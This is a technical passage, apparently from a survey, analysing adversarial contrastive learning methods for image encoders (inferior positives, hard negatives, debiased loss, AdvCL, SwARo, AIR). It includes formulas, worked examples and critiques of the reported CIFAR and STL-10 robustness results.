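|---|---|---|---|
| Clean views | Symmetric | All 1 | Ordinary InfoNCE |
| Clean and attacked views | Symmetric | All 1 | Usual adversarial contrastive loss |
| Any | Symmetric | Larger for similar negatives | Hard-negative weighting |
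| Any | Symmetric | Corrected for the expected share of false negatives | Debiased contrastive loss |
| Attacked views | Asymmetric | All 1 | Inferior positives |

The formula is more a common notation than a theory, since it doesn't determine which weights or asymmetry to use. Yu and colleagues propose two ways to choose them and a combination of the two.

### Inferior positives

The first answer is to let the attacked copy move more than the clean anchor. Write $\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(u,v)$ for the usual similarity when training treats $v$ as a constant, so that only $u$ moves. In code, this means stopping the gradient at $v$. The asymmetric similarity is

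$$
\mathrm{sim}^{\alpha}(z,a)=\alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z,a)+(1-\alpha)\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(a,z).
$$

$\alpha$ controls how much the clean feature moves. Only the attacked feature moves at $\alpha=0$, and only the clean feature moves at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=0.5$, both move equally. This gives the symmetric loss, except that every gradient is half as large, which adjusting the learning rate can offset.

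Stopping a gradient doesn't alter the value of a similarity, and the two coefficients add up to 1. So $\mathrm{sim}^{\alpha}$ has the same value for every $\alpha$, and so does the loss. Only the updates differ. With inner products, the forces on the anchor and on the attacked positive are

$$
-\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z}=\frac{\alpha}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\,(a-n_i),
\qquad
-\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial a}=\frac{1-\alpha}{t}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\Big)z .
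$$

The first expression also uses $\mathrm{sim}^{\alpha}$ for the negatives, so $\alpha$ scales down their push on the anchor as much as the positive's pull. This gives the whole adversarial comparison less influence over the anchor, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the push and the pull.

That can still be enough, because the full inferior-positive loss also contains a comparison between clean views:

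$$
\mathcal L^{\mathrm{IP}}=\mathcal L^{\mathrm{asym}}_{\text{clean pair}}(\alpha=0.5)+\gamma\,\mathcal L^{\mathrm{asym}}_{\text{attacked pair}}(\alpha),
$$

summed over images and positives, with $\gamma$ setting the weight on robustness. In the example with eleven negatives, the clean comparison moves the anchor down with a force of 0.362 before scaling. For $\gamma=1$, the total is

| $\alpha$ | Clean comparison | Attacked comparison | Net vertical force |
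|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.181 | +0.307 | +0.126 |
| 0.2 | −0.181 | +0.123 | −0.058 |

Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.2 reverses the anchor's direction, so the anchor moves away from the negative. It also strengthens the force on the attacked copy by 60%.

Yu and colleagues expect the attacked copies to become less misleading as the encoder improves, and to end up as harmless as any other strong augmentation. They therefore raise $\alpha$ during training according to the distance $d$ between an image's clean and attacked features:

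$$
\alpha=\alpha_{\min}+(d_{\max}-d)\,\frac{0.5-\alpha_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}} .
$$

During a warm-up period, $\alpha$ is fixed and the average distance over that period becomes $d_{\max}$. The developer chooses $d_{\min}$ and $\alpha_{\min}$. With $\alpha_{\min}=0.2$, $d_{\max}=1.2$ and $d_{\min}=0.4$, for example, $\alpha$ is 0.2 at a distance of 1.2, 0.35 at 0.8 and 0.5 at 0.4. (The formula has no cap, so at a distance of 0.2 it would give 0.575 and make the anchor chase the attacked copy.)

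Distance from the original is an imperfect measure of confusion, because a copy may move far away without coming close to any other image. A more direct test would check whether any negative is nearer to the copy than the original is, and training already computes the similarities needed.

### Hard negatives

The second answer is to push very similar negatives away harder. If an attacked copy of image 1 has moved close to image 2, it is such a negative when image 2 is the anchor, and the stronger push should drive it out of the wrong neighbourhood.

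Yu and colleagues take their weights from *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020), which developed label-free ways to favour negatives that are hard to distinguish from the anchor. Each negative's weight equals its original term, $\exp(\mathrm{sim}/t)$, so the weighted term is $\exp(2\,\mathrm{sim}/t)$. This is equivalent to halving the temperature for the negatives. In the three-point example, with $n$ as the anchor, the attacked copy has a similarity of 0.96 and the clean image has a similarity of 0. The weights increase the ratio of the copy's term to the clean image's from 6.8 to 46.5.

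The same weights increase the harm from false negatives, because images of the anchor's class also tend to resemble the anchor. In the earlier ten-class example, with a similarity of 0.5 within a class, 0 between classes and a temperature of 0.5, the weights raise the false negatives' share of the push from 23% to 45%. Yu and colleagues add a correction for false negatives to limit this harm.

### The positive-unlabelled correction

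Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, derived the correction from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains classifiers on examples of one class and a mixture of unlabelled examples. Let $p$ be the distribution of all images, $p^+$ that of images from the anchor's class and $p^-$ that of images from other classes. A random image belongs to the anchor's class with probability $\tau$, so

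$$
p=\tau p^+ +(1-\tau)p^-,
\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad
p^-=\frac{p-\tau p^+}{1-\tau}.
$$

Although sampling from $p^-$ requires labels, we can estimate averages over it without them. To do this, we average the exponential terms of random images, subtract $\tau$ times the average for positives, and divide by $1-\tau$. In the ten-class example, the exponential is 2.72 for an image of the same class and 1 for any other, so random images average $0.1\times2.72+0.9\times1=1.17$. The correction gives $(1.17-0.27)/0.9=1$, the average for true negatives.

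This works only if the positives are typical members of the class. An augmented copy of the anchor is much more similar to it than a typical member is. If its similarity is 0.9, its exponential is 6.05 and the estimate drops to 0.63, which is too low. At a temperature of 0.2, the same similarities give an estimate of about −7.7, and the loss may then require the logarithm of a negative number. Chuang and colleagues prevent this by keeping the estimate from falling below $e^{-1/t}$, the smallest value the exponential can take for features of length 1.

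They also bound the error from using few samples. At a temperature of 1 with $\tau=0.1$, 256 negatives contribute at most 0.39 to this error, and a single positive contributes at most 0.62, which falls to 0.31 with four positives. In clean training, the correction raised SimCLR's accuracy on STL-10 by 4.26 points. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where fewer negatives are false, it raised another contrastive method's accuracy from 73.58% to 74.6%.

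The formula for $p^-$ assumes that the negatives are drawn at random, independently of the anchor. But an attacker who sees the negatives chooses the anchor's perturbation based on them, so the corrected average is no longer an unbiased estimate for the attacked anchor.

### Sparing false negatives while weighting similar ones

Yu and colleagues weight the negatives by similarity but give the positives in the correction a weight of 1. The subtraction is then too small, because the weights have inflated the terms it should remove. In the ten-class example, the weighted exponentials are 7.39 and 1, which average 1.64. Subtracting $0.1\times2.72$ and dividing by 0.9 gives 1.52, although the true negatives average 1. Giving the positives the matching weight would restore the exact answer. With an augmented positive at a similarity of 0.9, the unweighted correction gives 1.15, because the positive's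 unusually large exponential makes up for much of the missing weight.

Even an exact correction changes only a sum, so each false negative still repels the anchor. The correction compensates by pulling the anchor harder towards its positives. If the positives were independent photographs of dogs, this extra pull would, on average, cancel the repulsion between dogs. With augmented positives, the extra pull is towards other versions of the same photograph, so other dogs can still end up far away. Gupta and colleagues remove suspected false negatives so that those images no longer repel the anchor, but this risks removing hard negatives too.

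The published formula has a separate flaw. After rearranging, Yu and colleagues give the positive term the weight

$$
\lambda^p=1-\frac{k}{M}\cdot\frac{\tau}{1-\tau},
$$

where $M$ is the number of positives. This is negative whenever $k/M$ exceeds $(1-\tau)/\tau$, which is 9 for $\tau=0.1$. With 510 negatives and two positives, it is about −27. The fraction inside the logarithm can then be negative or greater than 1, and the formula contains no floor like the one that Chuang and colleagues use. A workable implementation has to keep that floor and leave the numerator unweighted.

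### Results on CIFAR and STL-10

Yu and colleagues replaced the losses of RoCL and AdvCL, which adds pseudo-labels to contrastive training. All encoders are ResNet-18s. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy measured against 20-step PGD. "Clean" and "attacked" describe the images used to train the linear probe, and the last column gives results after retraining the whole network on attacked, labelled images.

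| Dataset | Pretraining | Standard, clean probe | Robust, clean probe | Robust, attacked probe | Robust, full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RoCL | 83.84 | 38.98 | 47.82 | 50.54 |
| | Inferior positives | 87.63 | 41.46 | 50.08 | 50.29 |
| | Hard negatives | 84.14 | 40.00 | 48.31 | 51.73 |
| | Both | 85.69 | 42.96 | 50.90 | 52.95 |
| | AdvCL | 81.35 | 51.00 | 52.38 | 53.35 |
| | Both | 83.15 | 52.65 | 53.19 | 53.74 |
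| CIFAR-100 | RoCL | 55.71 | 18.49 | 25.84 | 26.69 |
| | Inferior positives | 59.30 | 21.34 | 30.33 | 27.84 |
| | Hard negatives | 58.77 | 21.17 | 28.03 | 29.57 |
| | Both | 59.74 | 22.54 | 29.22 | 29.92 |
| | AdvCL | 47.98 | 27.99 | 28.29 | 29.48 |
| | Both | 50.59 | 29.12 | 28.45 | 30.66 |

The combined loss raises robust accuracy in every comparison here. The gains are largest for RoCL, at 4 points on both datasets with a clean probe, and smaller for AdvCL, which was already stronger. A better encoder matters less under full retraining, but the combined loss still adds 2.4 points for RoCL on CIFAR-10, bringing it to 52.95%. This is close to the 53.27% that Yu and colleagues measured for TRADES, which uses labels throughout.

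Much of the robust accuracy gained from inferior positives comes from better classification of clean images. On CIFAR-10, 46.5% of the images that RoCL's clean probe classifies correctly stay correct under attack. If that share had stayed the same, the rise in standard accuracy alone would have accounted for 1.8 of the 2.5 points gained. On CIFAR-100, it would have accounted for 1.2 of 2.9 points. With the combined loss, more of the gain comes from an increase in the share of correctly classified images that withstand attack, which accounts for 3.1 of the 4.0 points on CIFAR-10.

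To test transfer, Yu and colleagues trained AdvCL encoders on CIFAR images and fitted the classifiers to STL-10. With encoders from CIFAR-10, the combined loss raised standard accuracy with a clean probe from 64.45% to 67.19% but lowered robust accuracy from 37.25% to 37.00%. With encoders from CIFAR-100, it raised robust accuracy from 30.01% to 31.30%. The largest gain in robust accuracy, 1.48 points, came from hard negatives alone with an attacked probe. These effects are small, and each is a single figure with no measure of spread.

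### Under stronger attacks

The appendix repeats the tests with AutoAttack and with a longer version of PGD that makes five attempts of 40 steps each. Each cell shows robust accuracy in per cent before and after switching to the combined loss.

| Dataset and baseline | Classifier | Longer PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AdvCL | Clean probe | 51.05 → 52.01 | 43.48 → 42.92 |
| | Attacked probe | 52.30 → 52.77 | 43.93 → 43.01 |
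| | Full retraining | 52.90 → 53.51 | 49.58 → 50.28 |
| CIFAR-10, RoCL | Attacked probe | 42.58 → 43.54 | 31.81 → 30.37 |
| | Full retraining | 50.33 → 51.47 | 46.69 → 47.05 |
| CIFAR-100, AdvCL | Clean probe | 27.13 → 29.56 | 19.57 → 21.43 |
| | Attacked probe | 27.29 → 29.58 | 20.09 → 21.66 |
| | Full retraining | 29.48 → 30.46 | 24.46 → 25.06 |
| CIFAR-100, RoCL | Clean probe | 14.93 → 17.95 | 7.58 → 8.58 |
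| | Attacked probe | 22.59 → 24.46 | 11.93 → 11.69 |
| | Full retraining | 27.95 → 29.37 | 22.70 → 24.01 |

Under PGD, the combined loss helps in all eleven rows. Under AutoAttack, it helps in seven and hurts in four, including every CIFAR-10 row with a linear classifier. For those classifiers, the loss seems to have made PGD less effective without making the decisions more robust. The gains with full retraining also hold under AutoAttack, as do those for AdvCL on CIFAR-100.

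The robust accuracy of the original RoCL encoder with a clean probe also depends heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10, it is 38.98% under 20 steps of PGD, 32.47% under the longer PGD attack and 24.11% under AutoAttack. The rise from 38.98% to 42.96% was therefore measured under a weak attack.

Yu and colleagues also tested AdvCL on CIFAR-100 against other kinds of attack. With a clean probe, the combined loss raised accuracy from 47.94% to 52.62% under small rotations and distortions, and from 25.62% to 28.94% under colour channel changes. But with full retraining, accuracy under a single-pixel attack fell from 72.20% to 69.00%.

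### Ablations, collapse and training time

To isolate the parts of the method, Yu and colleagues built a plain model that uses two clean views and one adversarial view of each image, and trained it for 400 epochs on two GPUs.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 78.90% | 50.27% | 96 |
| With fixed $\alpha$ | 81.29% | 50.24% | 96 |
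| With $\alpha$ rising to 0.5 | 79.46% | 51.37% | 101 |
| Inferior positives and hard negatives | 81.19% | 51.31% | 101 |
| AdvCL | 81.35% | 51.00% | 182 |

A fixed $\alpha$ improves only standard accuracy. The schedule raises robust accuracy by 1.1 points (the running text gives 51.27% instead of 51.37%) but loses most of the gain in standard accuracy, and hard negatives restore it. According to the published abstract, the method requires no extra computation, although the schedule adds five seconds to each epoch. The combined method reaches about the same accuracy as AdvCL in 45% less time, which is perhaps its most useful practical result.

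In shorter runs of 200 epochs, values of $\alpha$ below 0.5 gave better accuracy than the symmetric loss, but performance began to drop when $\alpha$ fell below 0.2. At $\alpha=1$, where clean features are trained to match fixed attacked features, all images collapsed to a single point. Yu and colleagues take this as confirmation that attacked copies pull their originals towards other images. It shows that attacked features make bad fixed targets, but not that their resemblance to particular other images is the reason.

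The ablation for hard negatives uses AdvCL with a clean probe on CIFAR-10. The same model has a robust accuracy of 52.61% in the main results and 52.96% in the ablation. Its other five figures match, so one of the two accuracies is probably a misprint.

| AdvCL variant | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.35% | 51.00% |
| Weights and correction | 81.34% | 52.61% or 52.96% |
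| Weights only | 81.52% | 51.61% |
| Correction only | 76.93% | 50.01% |

The gain depends on using both the weights and the correction. The weights alone add only 0.6 points of robust accuracy, and the correction alone leaves the encoder worse than the original AdvCL, although Yu and colleagues conclude that the weights play the key role. The ten-class calculation suggests that the correction alone subtracts too much when positives are augmented copies, and that the weights offset this. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require comparing the corrected averages with labelled data during training.

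### Other explanations for the gain

A lower $\alpha$ reduces the attacked comparison's influence on clean features, so it resembles putting more weight on the clean loss. Tran and colleagues, who don't invoke identity confusion, found that extra clean weight raises standard accuracy a lot and robust accuracy a little. The fixed-$\alpha$ result fits that pattern, since standard accuracy rises by 2.4 points and robust accuracy doesn't change. Keeping $\alpha$ at 0.5 and lowering $\gamma$ instead would be a simple control, but Yu and colleagues don't report it.

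A second explanation comes from training without attacks. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Asymmetry for Siamese Representation Learning*, studied contrastive methods in which one branch, the source, learns by gradient descent and the other, the target, supplies the features to match. They found that learning generally benefits when the target's features vary less than the source's across views of one image. These are ImageNet accuracies after 100 epochs, with a baseline of 65.8%:

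| Change to the views | Applied to source | Applied to target |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small crops (more variance) | 69.9% | 57.1% |
| Mixing two scales of one image (more variance) | 67.3% | 52.8% |
| Stronger augmentation (more variance) | 66.7% | 62.2% |
| Weaker augmentation (less variance) | 51.0% | 67.2% |

With $\alpha$ below 0.5, the attacked view acts more like a source and the clean view more like a target. If attacked features also vary more, Wang and colleagues' rule predicts an improvement whether or not the attack has moved those features towards another image. One could separate the two explanations by replacing the attacked view with a random augmentation that shifts features equally far. If a low $\alpha$ helped just as much, confusion between identities would not be the cause of the improvement.

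Yu and colleagues' remaining evidence is indirect. Both of their methods increase the distances between negative pairs, and a two-dimensional plot shows clearer classes for RoCL with inferior positives than without. But some negative pairs come from the same class, and moving those apart doesn't help a classifier. Nobody counted how many attacked copies were closer to another image than to their own original, before or after the change, although the diagnosis is about this number.

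### What a proof would have to show

The paper offers a plausible diagnosis and a loss based on it, but no theorem. A proof could start with the conditions under which the pull and the push oppose each other. *DiReCT*, a 2026 paper on video generation, has a result of this kind for a model that learns to match one target and avoid another. In *DiReCT* (2026), the conflict becomes certain as the two targets approach each other. The same algebra applied to features gives

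$$
(a-z)^\top(z-n)=-\|a-z\|^2+(a-z)^\top(a-n).
$$

The left side is negative when the direction towards the positive conflicts with the direction away from the negative. As the attacked positive approaches the negative, the last term vanishes, so the two directions must conflict. In the three-point example, the left side is −1.68 for the attacked positive and +0.24 for the clean one.

Conflict at a single step isn't necessarily harmful, since pull and push also balance when ordinary contrastive training has converged. A proof of harm would need to show that symmetric training produces a worse encoder than training with $\alpha<0.5$, or takes longer to reach a good one.

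The existing bounds can't establish this, because they depend on the value of the loss, which $\alpha$ doesn't affect. If two encoders have the same attacked loss, the bounds give them the same guarantee, whatever $\alpha$ was used in training. The analysis would have to track the training updates instead, which is difficult because the clean and attacked features come from one network. Scaling their gradients differently gives an update that, in general, isn't the gradient of any loss, so even convergence isn't guaranteed. A linear encoder with a few well-separated images might be a manageable first case.

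*Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026), a paper on classifying radio signals, uses a similar method. It fixes the clean feature and pulls the attacked one towards it, as with the positive pair at $\alpha=0$, and presents a proof that this regularises the encoder and keeps its features stable. Nern and colleagues' bound shows that stability under attack is valuable. But the penalty is the same size whether or not the clean feature is fixed, so a low penalty alone can't explain why fixing it would be better.

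Existing theory applies more easily to the hard-negative form because its weights do change the loss value. For clean inputs, Chuang and colleagues prove that minimising the debiased loss amounts to minimising an upper bound on a supervised loss. An adversarial version of this result would have to handle both the similarity weights and negatives that the attacker has seen.

For either form, the last step of the proof is to get from photographs to classes. A theorem that attacked copies stay close to their originals would limit the feature shift, but a theorem about confusion between photographs would count harmless confusion between two dogs along with harmful confusion between a dog and a cat. Downstream robust risk depends on the harmful kind, so the proof would have to bound how often an attack on the contrastive loss moves features across a class boundary, and show that the asymmetric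 updates make this rarer.

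## Other corrections built on the same diagnoses

Training an encoder without labels gives it no information about which changes in its features cross a class boundary. AdvCL replaces the missing classes with clusters in its loss, and SwARo does so in its attack. Adversarial invariant regularization aims to separate an image's content from its style, without using classes.

### Pseudo-labels for a mismatch between tasks

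Fan and colleagues trace the loss of robustness between the two phases to their different tasks, since features trained to tell photographs apart may lack the class separation that a classifier needs. AdvCL therefore adds a classification task to pretraining. It passes the unlabelled images through a separate, already trained network, sorts the resulting features into $K$ clusters with the k-means algorithm, and uses each image's cluster $c(x)$ as a pseudo-label. The full loss is

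$$
L_{\mathrm{con}}(f)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(Wf(x+\delta),\,c(x)\big)\Big].
$$

The contrastive part compares four views of each image: two augmentations, an attacked copy and a version that keeps only fine detail. In the added part, the attacker pushes an image away from a weight vector that represents a whole cluster, much as a label-based attacker would.

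The ablation on CIFAR-10 uses a ResNet-18, a clean probe and PGD at $8/255$.

| Network that supplies the clusters | $K$ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no pseudo-labels) | – | 77.73% | 48.89% |
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | 10 | 80.34% | 50.10% |
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | 100 | 79.52% | 49.21% |
| SimCLR on ImageNet | 2 | 79.72% | 50.09% |
| SimCLR on ImageNet | 10 | 79.93% | 50.12% |
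| SimCLR on ImageNet | 500 | 78.96% | 49.03% |
| SimCLR on ImageNet | 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 together | 80.85% | 50.45% |

Pseudo-labels raise standard accuracy by up to 3.1 points and robust accuracy by up to 1.6. Most of this gain remains when the clusters come from CIFAR-10 alone, without the extra ImageNet photographs.

A simple bound suggests one way in which clusters could help. Take a classifier that names an image's cluster and then answers with the most common class in that cluster. It can be wrong under attack only if the attack changes the cluster or the image belongs to a minority class within its cluster, so

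$$
\text{robust error on classes}\;\le\;\text{robust error on clusters}+\text{share of minority images}.
$$

More clusters usually make the second term smaller and the first larger. With two clusters and ten equally common classes, the second term is at least 80%, so the bound guarantees very little. Yet two clusters worked as well as ten, so approximating the classes can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps it is enough for the encoder to resist attacks that move an example between broad groups, such as animals and vehicles.

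AdvCL's choice of which image to attack matters more than its pseudo-labels. Earlier methods attack augmented views, but AdvCL attacks the original, uncropped image. In a comparison where both versions used pseudo-labels and two clean augmentations, replacing two attacked augmentations with one attacked original raised robust accuracy from 43.51% to 50.19% and standard accuracy from 74.22% to 80.17%. This fits the diagnosis of Luo and colleagues, who found that the usual contrastive augmentations move training images about six times as far from the test distribution as the augmentations used in supervised adversarial training.

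Luo and colleagues also see a mismatch between the two tasks, but they address it after pretraining. DynACL, their method of gradually weakening the augmentation, has an optional stage that clusters the encoder's clean features, fits a linear classifier to the clusters and adversarially trains the whole network on the pseudo-labels. In *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that, with a clean probe on CIFAR-10, this stage raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.05% to 46.46% and standard accuracy from 75.39% to 79.81%.

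The benefit disappears when a developer retrains the whole network on labelled adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy is then 50.31% with the extra stage and 50.52% without it. On STL-10, it is 41.84% with the stage and 45.64% without it. Real labels remove the mismatch anyway, and the STL-10 result suggests that pseudo-labels can leave the network at a worse starting point.

### Attacks aimed at other clusters

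An ordinary instance-wise attack has no particular target class. Wahed, Tabassum and Lourentzou (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning by Permuting Cluster Assignments*, argue that such attacks ignore the groups in the data and may therefore transfer poorly to later tasks. Their method, SwARo, leaves InfoNCE unchanged and alters the attack:

1. Cluster the training images by their current features.
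2. Pair each image $x$ in the batch with a randomly chosen partner $x'$.
3. If the two are in different clusters, perturb $x$ to look more like $x'$. If they share a cluster, perturb $x$ to look less like $x'$.
4. Return to the original pairs and train the encoder to match the attacked view with the other view of the same image.

Each step of the attack is

$$
\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta+\eta\,\beta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\,\mathcal L(x+\delta,x')\big),
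$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\mathcal L$ treats $x'$ as the positive, and $\beta$ is $+1$ for a shared cluster and $-1$ otherwise.

Wahed and colleagues use 1,000 clusters on CIFAR-10, so many that the clustering has little effect. If the clusters are equal in size, two random images share a cluster only 0.1% of the time, although they share a class 10% of the time. Even perfectly pure clusters would therefore identify only one in a hundred partners from the image's own class. In almost every case, SwARo attacks towards another image chosen at random.

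The ablation on the number of clusters supports this reading. With 25 clusters, which could capture up to 40% of same-class partners, robust accuracy was 37.34%. It was 37.33% with 1,000 and 38.17% with 10,000. Wahed and colleagues interpret this as robustness to the choice of $K$, but it may mean that the clusters aren't contributing. Their ablations don't include the obvious control of attacking towards random partners without clustering.

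The targeted attack also seems to train robustness less effectively than RoCL's untargeted attack. SwARo mixes the two, using the targeted attack on 75% of batches in its main experiments. Raising that share from 10% to 90% increased standard accuracy from 84.11% to 89.13% but lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 39.58% to 35.95%. Under perturbations of limited Euclidean length, which were not used in training, robust accuracy fell from 73.80% to 42.02% at the smaller of the two sizes tested.

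Yu and colleagues would expect SwARo to cause a lot of identity confusion, because it deliberately moves a positive towards a different image and then pulls the two views together. But standard accuracy rises as the targeted attack becomes more common, when it should fall if the confusion did serious damage. This may be because the perturbation is weaker and so causes less confusion.

In Wahed and colleagues' comparisons, SwARo's ranking against other methods depends on the attack. Under PGD at $8/255$ with a clean probe, SwARo reaches 37.33%, RoCL 40.27% and ACL 41.39%. Under the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without a random start, SwARo reaches 45.78%, RoCL 37.07% and ACL 42.35%. An attacker can use whichever attack works better, so the encoders should be compared on their lower figures. By that measure SwARo is level with RoCL and four points behind ACL. SwARo is clearly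 better in standard accuracy, at 87.38% compared with 83.71% for RoCL and 80.91% for ACL.

### Content, style and a penalty for inconsistency

Xu and colleagues start from a causal model in which every image has content, such as a dog, and style, such as its colouring or framing. The two are independent, and only content affects the downstream label. Augmentation changes only the style. The attacker then builds an adversarial example from the augmented image and the encoder's parameters. Xu and colleagues argue that existing adversarial contrastive losses don't explicitly stop the response to an attack from depending on style. For instance, a grey crop of a dog might be easier to attack than a coloured one.

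Their correction is adversarial invariant regularization (AIR). Let $x^u$ be the image after augmentation $u$, and $\tilde x^u$ the attacked version of $x^u$. Two scores describe the path from the original image to the attacked one:

$$
g_u(x)=\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(f(x),f(\tilde x^u))/t}}{\sum_{x'\in B}e^{\mathrm{sim}(f(x'),f(\tilde x'^u))/t}},
\qquad
h_u(x)=\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(f(\tilde x^u),f(x^u))/t}}{\sum_{x'\in B}e^{\mathrm{sim}(f(\tilde x'^u),f(x'^u))/t}} .
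$$

Each score compares how well the image matches its own attacked copy with how well the other images in the batch $B$ match theirs. For two augmentations $i$ and $j$, the penalty is

$$
L_{\mathrm{AIR}}=\sum_{x\in B}g_i(x)h_i(x)\,\ln\frac{g_i(x)h_i(x)}{g_j(x)h_j(x)} .
$$

The full method adds half of this penalty to the adversarial contrastive loss, plus half of an earlier version for clean images.

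The penalty can be lower for inconsistent scores than for perfectly consistent ones. It has the form of a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. But the products $g_uh_u$ don't add up to 1, so the penalty can be negative. In a batch of two images, suppose augmentation $i$ gives $g=(0.9,0.1)$ and $h=(0.1,0.9)$, while augmentation $j$ gives 0.5 for every score. The products are then 0.09 and 0.25 for both images, and the penalty is $2\times0.09\times\ln(0.09/0.25)=-0.18$, whereas perfectly consistent scores give zero.

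Using separate divergences for $g$ and $h$ solves the problem, because each set of scores does add up to 1. Xu and colleagues tested this version as an ablation. On CIFAR-10 with a clean probe, it reached 38.55% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, only 0.15 percentage points below the 38.70% for the product.

### What the theorems say about downstream tasks

Theorem 1, which is meant to justify the causal model, states that minimising the ACL loss is equivalent to maximising the probability of matching each clean or attacked view with its partner. The proof replaces a sum of logarithms with a sum of probabilities, which can have a different maximum. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a larger sum than 0.5 and 0.5, but a smaller sum of logarithms. The theorem would be correct if it were stated for the product of the probabilities. The penalty doesn't depend on the theorem.

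Proposition 4 extends style independence to the second phase. It treats each training image as its own fine class and assumes that the downstream classes are groups of these. If the prediction of the fine class doesn't depend on style under any permitted perturbation, then neither does the prediction of the downstream class. The proof averages over the fine classes, whose relation to the downstream classes doesn't depend on style.

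The proposition establishes that predictions under attack are consistent, not that they are correct. A classifier that gives every input the same label also satisfies its conclusion. If every attacked feature points in the opposite direction from its original, all the scores in the batch are equal and the penalty is zero, yet the encoder has no robustness. Any guarantee of low robust risk has to come from the contrastive loss. Training also checks consistency only at the perturbations that PGD finds, whereas the proposition assumes it for all of them. Xu and colleagues are suitably cautious, writing that style independence perhaps helps with perturbed inputs.

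In the experiments, AIR mainly improves standard accuracy. With a clean probe on CIFAR-10, it raises ACL's standard accuracy from 78.27% to 80.03% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.39% to 38.89%. For DynACL, standard accuracy rises by 2.7 points and robust accuracy by 0.1. On STL-10, DynACL gains 2.7 points in standard accuracy and 1.2 in robust accuracy. The reported deviations of less than 0.1 points come from repeating the second phase three times on one pretrained encoder, so they don't measure variation between pretraining runs.

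If AIR made the encoder less sensitive to style, its advantage on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images should grow as the damage gets worse. For DynACL on CIFAR-10, the advantage instead shrinks from 2.7 points at the mildest severity to 0.8 at the worst, and for ACL it shrinks from 2.0 to 1.5. AIR improves the features overall, but these results don't show the specific benefit the causal model predicts.

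### When the guess about the classes is wrong

All these methods replace missing labels with an assumption. For A-InfoNCE, Yu and colleagues follow Chuang and colleagues in treating the collision probability $\tau$ as a tuning parameter. In the earlier ten-class example, with typical class members as positives, the uncorrected average is 1.17 and the true one is 1. The corrected average is 1.16 if $\tau$ is set to 0.01 and 0.51 if it is set to 0.3. Setting $\tau$ too low barely reduces the error, and setting it too high removes much of the push from true negatives.

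For AdvCL, a poor choice of $K$ lowers robust accuracy by about one point, and even 500 clusters did no worse than using no pseudo-labels. Averaging over several values of $K$ removes most of the risk. Adaptive false-negative cancellation needs a similarity threshold instead, and a bad threshold removes the wrong negatives. SwARo's results barely change with the number of clusters, probably because it hardly uses them.

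AIR doesn't require the number of classes, but someone has to decide which changes count as style. If the later task is to separate ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, recolouring changes the content, and the penalty trains the encoder to ignore colour, which the task depends on. The experiments don't test this failure because CIFAR-10 classes seldom depend on colour alone. Style and content are also rarely independent. For example, photographs of ships tend to be blue. *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning* derives another method, GSA-RSL, from a bound. The GSA-RSL loss doesn't rely on guesses about classes, but the theory behind it still assumes that positives come from the anchor's class.

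### Which published comparisons are fair

The main experiments on these methods all use a ResNet-18 and $\varepsilon=8/255$, but they differ in training length and in the attack used for testing. Xu and colleagues trained their ACL and DynACL variants for 1,000 epochs. Wahed and colleagues trained SwARo for 2,000 epochs, and its robust accuracy was only 33.03% after 1,000. Yu and colleagues saw severe overfitting when they trained AdvCL for the original 1,000 epochs, so they stopped at 400. They also trained the plain three-view model for 400 epochs, so its comparison with AdvCL is fair on training length.

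Baseline results vary even more between papers. With a clean probe on CIFAR-10, RoCL's accuracy under AutoAttack is 24.11% in Yu and colleagues' tests, 28.38% in Fan and colleagues' and 34.23% in Tran and colleagues'. This ten-point range is larger than the gain from any correction in this section, so a method's lead over RoCL in one paper is weak evidence of how it compares with a method tested in another. Results for AdvCL are more consistent, ranging from 39.76% to 43.48% across four papers.

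Xu and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison. They used Yu and colleagues' code to train and test four variants on CIFAR-10, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdvCL | 80.78% | 42.58% |
| AdvCL with AIR | 81.53% | 43.24% |
| AdvCL with A-InfoNCE | 83.18% | 42.68% |
| AdvCL with both | 83.99% | 42.84% |

The two corrections together add 3.2 points of standard accuracy and 0.3 points of robust accuracy. Each entry is a single figure, and the robust accuracies are close enough that another set of training runs could change their order.
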